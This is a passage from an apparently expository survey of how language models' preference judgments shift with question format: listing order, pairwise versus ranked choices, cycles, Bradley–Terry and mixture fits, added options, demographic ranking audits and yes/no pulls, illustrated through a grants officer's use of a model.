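Suppose the officer's model chooses A with probability 0.95 when A comes first, and B with probability 0.95 when B comes first. Averaged over both orders, the split is 50–50, as in the earlier example with splits of 90–10 and 10–90. If she uses only one order, she sees 95% confidence in a choice that depends on which application she listed first.

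When the models chose the same passage in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time, so checking both orders was useful. Token confidence was not useful. For Gemma 3 4B on one set of queries, it averaged 97.9% for right choices and 96.3% for wrong ones.

The models in this study were highly confident even when they judged passages alone, so high confidence was not limited to comparisons. When they judged a single passage as relevant or not, their average confidence was above 95% for right and wrong answers alike. On a four-point scale, it was mostly above 90%, yet they rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did. Their confidence did not reliably separate good judgments from bad ones in either format.

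Contradictions are more common when the options are close. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between options in both layouts and counted how often they contradicted themselves by picking the same position each time. They never did so in 1,260 comparisons where one option was clearly better, but they did in 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off and 42% of those where the two options had equal objective value. A model can pass a test of order on easy pairs and still fail on close ones, where the officer most needs its help.

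### How often scores and comparisons agree

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the higher-scored of two answers also wins the comparison between them. Feng and colleagues used 650 questions with six candidate answers each. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. Thirteen models scored each answer twice, and Feng and colleagues averaged the two scores.

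The scores and comparisons agreed on 46% to 78% of easy pairs and 20% to 42% of hard ones, with GPT-5 Chat highest on both sets. Chance agreement isn't 50% when ties are possible, so a rate of 20% is not necessarily worse than chance. If 60% of pairs tie on scores, as they did for GPT-5 in the earlier experiment, and the comparison produces a winner in each of those pairs, agreement can't exceed 40% even if the two formats never favour opposite answers. The formats often give different results, but these figures don't measure how often the preference reverses.

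The comparisons were also unstable. Reversing the order changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5 Chat's on 14% and 44%. These figures include changes between a win and a tie, as well as random variation between runs. When Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, the people's judgments conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The human figures include ordinary disagreement between people, so they don't show how often reversing the order would change one person's judgment.

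Feng and colleagues suspected that models were applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had a model write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair, inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%. This fits the idea that the model partly constructs its preference while answering, though most of the inconsistency remained.

### Prices that conflict with trade-offs

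Comparing averages over repeated answers can separate lasting conflicts from noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. They also presented two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the offers to be equally attractive.

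Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $480 for flight Y, which costs $350. X is then worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $130 more, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model answers "$10" when asked how much the price of Y could rise, its answers disagree about the size of the preference. If it answers "−$20", they disagree about which flight is the better offer.

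Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers. They counted a disagreement when the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates excluded zero. They counted a reversal only when the two estimates favoured opposite offers and each was clearly different from zero.

| Model | Estimates disagree | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|
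| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Chance would produce disagreements in about 5% of pairs, so noise can't explain these results. Procedure invariance clearly failed for the size of the preference but failed much less often for its direction, where even a 12.5% reversal rate means only six of the 48 pairs.

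Qwen's low rate of disagreement isn't good evidence that it was more consistent. Ford and colleagues fitted one set of item values to each model's answers, and the average error for flights and hotels was largest for Qwen. If Qwen's answers also varied more from run to run, its confidence intervals would be wider, so fewer disagreements would count.

The second question also differs from an ordinary compare question because it asks for a payment that would make two offers equal. A model could calculate that payment badly but still choose sensibly between the offers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model's prices and trade-offs aren't interchangeable, but weaker evidence about how often its scores would conflict with a simple choice between A and B.

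### What a forced choice hides

When a compare question accepts only "A" or "B", the officer can't tell a strong preference from a slight one or none. *Mind the Gap* let 24 models decline to choose when it asked which of two values should generally take priority, using 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness. Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, meaning that the values were equally important or that it depended.

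The researchers also gave the same models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions that supported different values. For example, one action might protect a patient while the other required telling the truth. The values behind the chosen action counted as winners and those behind the other action as losers. This produced a second ranking of the 16 values, and the researchers used Spearman correlation to compare it with the ranking from the abstract questions.

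| Where neutral answers were allowed | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Neither | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions only | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers dropped neutral answers before calculating the rankings. In the abstract questions, this left only comparisons where the model had picked a value without being forced to, and those picks predicted its choices in the dilemmas better. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, many rarely chose an action, which left few decisions for the second ranking. A model that was neutral 98% of the time would have made only 60 decisions in 3,000 dilemmas, too few to rank 16 values reliably.

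The collapse in the last row could therefore come mostly from the lack of data, so it doesn't show that the models' choices contradicted their stated values. The first two rows are more informative, but wording might also have contributed to the increase, because the version with neutral options used its own five templates.

The neutral answers may reflect real indecision. If models chose neutral at random, dropping those answers would leave less data without making the remaining answers more predictive. But the correlation rose, which suggests that models chose neutral more often where a forced choice would have carried little information.

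Neutral answers could also be a habit from training. Companies often train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contested questions, and a model could apply that habit even when it reliably favours one option. The large differences between model families fit this explanation, because it seems unlikely that the families differ as much in how firm their preferences are. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked an action, while 8-billion-parameter Mistral models were neutral nearly every time. Gemma 3 4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases, whereas Qwen3 8B mostly answered "depends" to the abstract questions.

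The two readings are compatible. Training could set how strong a preference must be before the model states it, and the model could be neutral mostly when its preferences are weak. This would explain both the higher correlation and the differences between families. The threshold also seems to depend on the task, since the models in Tripathi and colleagues' experiment almost never called a tie between equally good responses. "Depends" can also be the right answer to an abstract question. Whether privacy should take priority over truthfulness may depend on facts that the question leaves out, in which case a model that answers "depends" isn't undecided.

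The officer could test the readings by asking the same question with and without a neutral option. Suppose the model answers "equal" 70 times in 100 replies, A 27 times and B 3 times. She then removes the "equal" option and asks again in both orders and several wordings. If the model splits about evenly, or its choice follows the order, the neutral answers probably reflected indecision. If it chooses A about 90% of the time in every version, the neutral answers hid a consistent leaning towards A.

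## What does asking for a ranking reveal, and what does it distort?

The grants officer can get a ranking of her four applications by giving the model all four in one rank question, or by asking a compare question about every pair and combining the answers. Four applications make 6 pairs, or 12 questions if she asks about each pair in both orders. A hundred applications make 4,950 pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends comparing only some of the pairs for sets of hundreds of items.

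Repeated rankings contain information that pairwise choices lack. Suppose one model ranks four applications ABCD half of the time and DCBA the other half, while another model ranks them at random. Both models split 50–50 on every pair. The officer can tell the models apart only by their rankings, because the first uses two orders and the second uses all 24.

A rank question also makes the model give an order even if its choices between pairs don't fit any single order. The officer can find that out only by asking about the pairs.

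### From pairwise choices to one score per option

The usual way to combine pairwise choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the Davidson model without ties. It gives each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

If the model chooses A over B 80% of the time, A's score is 1.39 higher than B's. If it also chooses B over C 80% of the time, B's score is 1.39 higher than C's. A's score is then 2.77 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 94% of the time. The officer can use this estimate without asking the model to compare A and C, or she can ask and test the prediction. If A wins only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

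The scores always put the options in a single order. As *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. This property is called *transitivity*, and a model's actual choices may lack it.

### Confident choices that fit no order

Suppose the model chooses application A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. Each answer distribution has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so every comparison looks fairly certain. But the choices form a cycle, so any ranking of the three applications contradicts at least one of those choices.

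If the officer fits Bradley–Terry scores to these choices, all three applications get the same score. The fit matches each application's predicted wins to its actual wins, and each application wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, which is half overall. Equal scores predict a 50–50 split for every pair, with an entropy of 1 bit. They therefore make the model look indifferent, although it had a 90% preference in every comparison.

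Repeated rankings can't reproduce this cycle either, because any single order agrees with at most two of the three choices. Over many rankings, the percentages for "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A" can therefore add up to at most 200, while the model's pairwise choices add up to 270. The average for the three choices can't exceed 67% in rankings, so the model will look less decisive about at least some pairs than in direct comparisons.

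### How often choices contradict each other

Deciding each pair among three options by coin flip produces a cycle a quarter of the time, a useful baseline for reported rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The paper excluded cases where two of the three comparisons already ruled out a cycle, so coin flips would have produced a rate above 25%.

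In an early study that tested coherence in several ways, *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) gave five models 1,140 exam questions with four possible answers each. When the models compared two answers in both orders, their rate of making the same choice ranged from 67% (GPT-4o) to 83% (Qwen 1.5 110B). The models scored between 89% and 97% on transitivity, compared with 59% for random choices.

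The high transitivity scores are weaker evidence of coherent choices than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues calculated them separately for each listing order. A model that always chose the first-listed answer would get a perfect score, since its choices would follow the order of the list. A position effect can therefore make choices look coherent when an experimenter lists the options in a fixed order, and random when the experimenter shuffles the order for each comparison.

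Zhao and colleagues also asked for rankings with the worst answer first. These were the exact reverse of the best-first rankings for only 28% to 45% of questions. The two rankings agreed on the best answer more often, for 61% to 85% of questions. Exam questions may exaggerate this inconsistency, because a model that can identify the right answer has little basis for ordering the wrong ones.

The wording of the question also affects how consistent the choices are. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* measured the smallest share of choices that would have to be discarded to leave a consistent order. For numbers, the share was 0.2% when the model was asked which number it "would put first" and a third when it was asked which one it would "personally fancy". A model that always chose the first-listed number would have a share of one half, because its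 choice would reverse whenever the two numbers were swapped.

The nearly perfect result may not show a firm preference, because the words "put first" could have led the model to sort the numbers by size. Similarly, one wording of the question about names produced choices in almost alphabetical order. A model can be consistent because it follows a simple rule unrelated to what the researcher wants to measure.

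### Consistency within a run and between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate two kinds of reliability. To measure consistency within one run, they use the *coefficient of consistency*,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

where $T$ is the number of three-option cycles and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. Four applications contain four groups of three, of which at most two can be cycles, so a single cycle gives a coefficient of 0.5. A model that chose at random would also average 0.5 with four applications, but only about 0.03 with a hundred. The officer therefore learns little from the coefficient for a short list.

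*Kendall's τ* measures agreement between the rankings from different runs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for chance agreement and −1 for reversed rankings. A model can contradict itself within each run and still produce the same final ranking, if it makes the same contradictory choices every time. It can also make perfectly consistent choices within each run but follow a different order each time, so the rankings disagree.

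Pokharel and colleagues tested three small open models on four sets of real records, three of people who needed housing in St. Louis and one of patients arriving at an emergency department. In each run, a model compared people in 40% of the possible pairs, in random listing order. Llama 3 8B was the most consistent within runs on all four sets. Qwen2.5 7B had the most similar rankings between runs on all four, but it was the least consistent within runs on three.

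Low agreement between runs can come from comparing too few pairs, even when the model's judgments aren't poor. In a simulation with 30 items and a coefficient of 0.86, rankings from two random samples of the choices had an average τ of only about 0.55 when each sample covered a fifth of the pairs. Comparing more pairs is the remedy in that case.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the rate of cycles stayed about the same as they added people to a list. In their Bradley–Terry simulation, where the scores were evenly spaced, the rate fell as the list grew. This difference is weak evidence against the Bradley–Terry model because they made the shorter lists by picking people at random from the full one, and a random subset has the same expected rate of cycles whatever process produced the choices.

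### Seven moral values in sixty tests

*Do large language models rank moral values?* tested whether language models' choices between wrongful acts are transitive. Each act violated one of seven values, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, and the model had to say which of two acts was worse. Each of five models compared all 21 pairs of values at six levels of severity and in both presentation orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probabilities from the first token of each answer, with reasoning turned off.

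| Test | What the 21 probabilities must fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | One order, with every choice agreeing at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| Firm order | One order, with every choice agreeing at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture | Random draws from any number of orders | 13 of 60 |

If a model decided each of the 21 pairs by a coin flip, only about one set in 400 would fit an order and so pass even the weak test. The models' choices therefore had a lot of structure, though only eight sets passed the firm test, six of them from GPT-5.2.

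The structure also depended on which act came first. The researchers compared the two presentation orders for each model and severity level. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or how the choices failed to form one. In one case, Grok ranked physical care as the most serious violation in the original order and second from last in the reversed order.

The figure of 26 includes any change, so swapping two neighbouring values counts as much as a complete reversal. In 8 of the 30 comparisons, the order affected whether the choices formed a ranking at all.

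Averaging hid the problem. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets, though it may still describe a broad tendency.

Even the broad tendency is hard to interpret, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every severity level. The models may have been responding to that difference in severity instead of ranking the values.

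### One order or several?

Cycles could also arise because a model switches between several consistent orders. Suppose it uses ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. It would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A 67% of the time each, because each of these preferences holds in two of the three orders. These majority choices form a cycle, even though every answer came from a consistent ranking.

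Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that several underlying orderings describe a language model's preferences better than one ordering with random errors. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair in four wordings and in both orders.

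Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single order with random errors could explain the models' choices. If each option has one score and independent errors of the same kind, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as B does. The models broke this rule more often than expected by chance in nearly every combination of model and task. They also broke it when the researchers looked at one wording and one listing order at a time.

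The proposed alternative combines several sets of Bradley–Terry scores. The model uses set $k$ with probability $\pi_k$, so the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}$$

The full version also lets some choices be random guesses. A model with more scores always fits the data it was fitted to better, so Chawla and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. The mixture predicted these as well as or better than a single order in most cases. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

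Better prediction doesn't show that the orders represent different values. City populations have only one correct order, but four of the seven models appeared to use more than one. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular cities. For the moral choices, they say the orders still need independent confirmation, and that errors affecting related items together could produce the same pattern.

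In the moral-values test, only 13 of 60 sets fit any combination of orders. This seems to contradict the mixture, but the test required an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues tested whether several orders predict choices better than one. The moral-values test also kept the presentation orders separate, and its results show that averaging makes a mixture easier to fit. Some of the orders that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore belong to different question forms.

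A mixture also can't explain every cycle. Each part of it is equivalent to drawing rankings at random, so the 67% limit applies to the whole mixture, and it can't produce the 90% cycle between A, B and C. If the officer found a cycle that strong within one question form, switching between consistent orders couldn't be the reason.

### What happens when the list gets longer

A question that asks for the best of several options works like a rank question that stops after first place. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used such questions to study moral choices. They had GPT-4o write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions based on six moral foundations. The models judged each action alone, then chose between two, three or all six. GPT-4o's answers show how much the results can differ:

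| Action based on | Accepted when shown alone | Chosen among all six |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 91% | 29% |
| Sanctity | 83% | 7% |
| Liberty | 77% | 18% |
| Authority | 76% | 9% |
| Fairness | 68% | 33% |
| Loyalty | 44% | 4% |

GPT-4o could accept the sanctity action 83% of the time and choose it only 7% of the time without contradicting itself, because it accepted an average of 4.4 of the six actions when it saw them alone but could choose only one from the full list. The change in order is more informative. Sanctity fell from second when GPT-4o judged the actions alone to fifth when it chose among them, while fairness rose from fifth to first. An action can be acceptable in nearly every dilemma but rarely the best one available, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of what the model would choose.

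The results for three options are harder to believe. GPT-4o picked loyalty 13% of the time when the only other option was care, but 27% of the time when liberty was also available. If the model chooses according to one preference order or a mixture of them, adding an option can't make it pick loyalty more often. Random picks could produce this result only if they made up more than two thirds of the three-option answers. The other three models with published figures show the same pattern, which suggests a problem with the three-option questions or their scoring. The results for one and six options don't depend on the three-option results.

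A stricter condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when other options join the list. If the model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and C then joins and takes half of all the answers, A should get 30% and B 20%. Extending Bradley–Terry scores to longer lists by making each option's share proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$ implies this condition.

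Breaking the condition can be reasonable. In the standard example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. A company then adds an identical blue bus. The two buses should split the existing passengers and half of commuters should still drive, whereas constant odds would leave only a third driving. The same would happen if the officer added a near-copy of application B to her list.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested the condition on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They used almost 300,000 calls to sort customer requests and news stories into categories. For each text, they tracked the odds of the correct category against its strongest rival as they added other categories.

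Adding an option of any kind tested moved the odds more than repeating the same call did. On the customer requests, the natural log of the odds typically shifted by 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 between repeated calls. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability moved the odds. A shift of 0.3 would turn a 70% preference into 63% or 76%. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, enough to turn 70% into 46% or 86%.

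Adding a paraphrase of the rival produced a result close to the bus example. The correct category's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while the rival and its paraphrase shared the rest. Rajput and colleagues removed the dependence on the list by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability was then 8.7 percentage points less accurate. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test of added options on an open decision model, and the condition failed there too.

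These experiments used texts with correct categories, so the size of the shift may differ for a choice such as the foundation's. They still cast doubt on the earlier shortcut of rescaling A's and B's probabilities of ranking first to get A's chance of beating B. If C and D change the odds between A and B, the rescaled figure won't match the answer to a direct comparison. The officer can check this by asking about A and B with and without C and D.

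### Does ranking change who is favoured?

Asking for a ranking instead of ratings can reverse the direction of a small preference between groups. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on appeals for financial help, with names that suggested the claimant's race and gender. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, and Black claimants placed about the same as White claimants.

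Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, which have open weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each domain, they put each of 40 names on each of 12 profiles. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four.

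The reversal did not reappear. Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed from ratings to rankings. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons across domains, groups and formats, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

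Some groups of four contained the same profile under four names, one for each race. The models tied all four applications every time. They also tied every group in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which suggests that the ties between names were not just an attempt to avoid appearing biased. They never tied the groups that mixed stronger and weaker profiles. Since a tie is a sensible answer to identical applications, the researchers used the mixed groups to look for a preference.

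List order had a measurable effect in the mixed groups. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average, equivalent to one place in every ninth ranking. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The interval for the gap between the two effects includes zero, so the data don't establish that list order mattered more. Listing each application equally often in each position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, keeps this effect from favouring any group.

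Uneven sampling can create a false result in an audit. In a check on wording, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower under one reworded version of the rating question, but the researchers found that their sampling had given those names weaker profiles. When they compared the same profiles, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01.

The null result is stronger for some tests than for others. The table shows the difference in ratings between Black and White applicants, and the smallest difference in rank that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting:

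| Domain | Rating difference (95% interval) | Smallest detectable rank difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074 positions |
| Lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 positions |
| Triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 positions |

The ratings don't rule out a small advantage for Black applicants in hiring and lending, about half the size of the one Lukk found. The rankings are conclusive only for hiring, where Vohra and Ravikiran added 3,000 requests after seeing their first results. With the extra data, they could rule out a penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions. In lending and triage, they could have missed a penalty as large as the published 0.067 positions.

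The comparison with the earlier result is also indirect, because Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants, whereas the enlarged hiring test compared Black and White applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid appeals on their five models, both estimates were in the same direction as the published ones, but neither was clearly different from zero. Something about the aid appeals may therefore produce the reversal, but the audit can't confirm that.

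The audit tested whether a model's verdicts change when the name, format or position changes. It ran at temperature 0 and took one answer to each request, with reasoning turned off where the provider allowed it. It didn't measure entropy, so it can't show whether the models were more certain when they ranked applications than when they rated them. It also allowed ties throughout. A ranking that forbids ties forces the model to order even identical applications, and Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that this may cause part of the published reversal.

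## Why does the form of a question change the answer when the content stays the same?

Suppose the grants officer asks a model, "Do you approve of funding application A? Answer only with yes or no", and it replies "no". The model may be against funding A, or it may tend to answer "no" whatever the question, or tend to pick the answer that the prompt lists last. Asking the same question again can't distinguish these explanations, because all three would lead to another "no".

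In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Most of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations and about 1.35 million calls in total. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for a greater good and the other keeps to the rule. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two veterinary ones.

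### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

The usual check on a yes-or-no question is to reverse it. A model that supports application A should say "yes" to "Do you approve of funding A?" and "no" to "Do you oppose funding A?". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the answer supports A when "yes" is the supporting answer, as in the first question. Let $p_-$ be the same probability when "no" is the supporting answer. Huang combines them into two numbers:

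$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The *stance* $z$ runs from −1 (always against A) to 1 (always for A). The *pull* $b$ is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no".

| Model's behaviour | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Stance $z$ | Pull $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports A in both questions | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Says "no" to both questions | 0% | 100% | 0 | −1 |
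| Says "yes" to "approve" 60% of the time and to "oppose" 80% of the time | 60% | 20% | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The pull also equals twice the average share of "yes" answers, minus 1. In the last row, the model answers "yes" 70% of the time on average, which gives 0.4.

Reversing the question still leaves the word and the position mixed together, because the prompt lists "yes" first both times. Huang therefore asked every question with "no or yes" as well. If the model favours the word "no", the new order makes no difference to $b$. If it favours whichever answer comes last, $b$ changes sign. So half the sum of the two pulls is the part due to the word, and half the difference is the part due to the position:

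$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b_{\text{yes first}} + b_{\text{no first}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b_{\text{yes first}} - b_{\text{no first}})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.48 with "no" first. The average, −0.70, is the effect of the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the effect of its position. With "approve" and "oppose" questions weighted equally, the model said "yes" about 5% of the time when "yes" came first and 26% when "no" came first.

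A lean towards "no" could come from the word itself or from a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no". Half of these questions used A for yes and half used B. With two verbs and two listing orders, this gave eight forms. Across all eight, the effects of the stance, the letter and the position cancel out. Any remaining lean towards the affirmative answer is the *verdict effect*.

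### Opposite problems in two models

The table shows the pulls for seven of the 23 configurations. Positive numbers are pulls towards "yes", towards the first-listed answer or towards the affirmative verdict, and the largest possible pull is 1.

| Model | Usual test ("yes" first) | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
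| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 has the largest pull in the usual test, but that pull comes from the word and the position. When letters replaced "yes" and "no", the model did not clearly lean towards either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test, but with letters it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, averaged over questions about approving and questions about opposing.

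Being undecided isn't enough to produce Sonnet 4.5's pattern of answers. A judge with no view on application A could honestly say that it neither approves nor opposes, but it would also choose the letter that means "no" both times, which Sonnet 4.5 didn't do. This evidence is thin, since only 11 of the 18 dilemmas had a complete set of readable replies to the lettered questions. Huang also points to GPT-5.4 mini, which was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas but had almost no bias towards "no".

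Luna's verdict effect appeared again with four other pairs of labels, including 1 and 2, and at all three reasoning settings, but it depended heavily on how Huang reversed the question. The first version only changed "approve" to "oppose". The second rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, as if the officer had asked "Should we leave A unfunded?" instead of "Should we fund A?". Luna's verdict effect then fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes-or-no questions. Sonnet 4.5's pull in the usual test grew slightly, from −0.91 to −0.96. The figure of +0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers approve-or-oppose questions and is weak evidence of a general tendency to agree.

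Luna's results are also hard to reconcile. A yes-or-no question has an affirmative verdict too, so an effect of +0.42 should show up there unless something cancels it. Cancelling it would take a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no". Yet when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned towards "I do" by 0.29. Perhaps translating a verdict into a label creates part of the effect, but Huang's experiments don't show whether it does.

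Pulls of this kind were common. Of 276 estimates of these pulls, 139 differed from zero at the 95% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 14. After correcting for the number of tests and ignoring pulls of 0.05 or less, Huang still found at least one pull in 20 of the 23 configurations.

A model's position pull can change direction with the form of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last-listed answer by 0.13 when the answers were "yes" and "no", and towards the first-listed by 0.13 when they were "+" and "−". Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the last-listed answer in Huang's yes-or-no questions, but in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* it chose the first of two names 82% of the time. An officer who measured the position effect in one kind of question, such as the hiring audit's rankings, couldn't use the result to correct answers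 to another kind.

### Why form matters most near a tie

A pull affects some decisions more than others. Studying this required a measure of stance separate from yes-or-no answers, so Huang used ratings. For each dilemma, the models answered 24 questions rating how acceptable or right each course of action was. The questions varied in wording, scale length and which end of the scale was favourable. The rated stance $\theta$ is the average score for one course minus the average score for the other, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie.

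Huang then described the yes-or-no answers with this formula:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $m$ is the pull of the form, in the same units as the stance. One form adds it to the stance and the reversed form subtracts it. The *hedging width* $s$ sets how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The model switches almost completely from one answer to the other at the tie when $s$ is small, and gives mixed answers over a wide range of stances when $s$ is large.

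Suppose the officer's model slightly favours funding A, with $\theta = 0.1$, $m = 0.4$ and $s = 0.1$. In the form that helps A, the fraction is (0.1 + 0.4)/0.1 = 5, and $\sigma(5)$ is 99%. In the reversed form, it is (0.1 − 0.4)/0.1 = −3, and $\sigma(-3)$ is 5%. The table gives results for this stance and two stronger ones, with the same $m$ and $s$.

| Stance $\theta$ | Support for A in one form | Support for A in the other | Entropy of each form (bits) |
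|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 5% | 0.06 and 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 0.00 and 0.13 |

In the first row, the model looks nearly certain in both forms, but its two answers contradict each other. Pooling them gives 1 bit of entropy, 0.83 bits of which come from the difference between the forms. Either form alone would make the model look decided, although overall it is close to evenly split.

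The second row shows that a pull can also hide a preference. In one form, the pull moves the model exactly to the tie, so the model looks completely undecided, even though it looks completely certain in the other form. A similar effect could explain why MoralChoice's Compare template produced higher entropy than the other two templates. The survey didn't measure stance separately, so its data can't be used to test this explanation.

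The pull has almost no effect in the third row, because a stance of 0.8 is so far from the tie that subtracting 0.4 still leaves the model firmly in favour of A. In general, the model favours opposite answers under the two forms only when the stance is between $-m$ and $m$.

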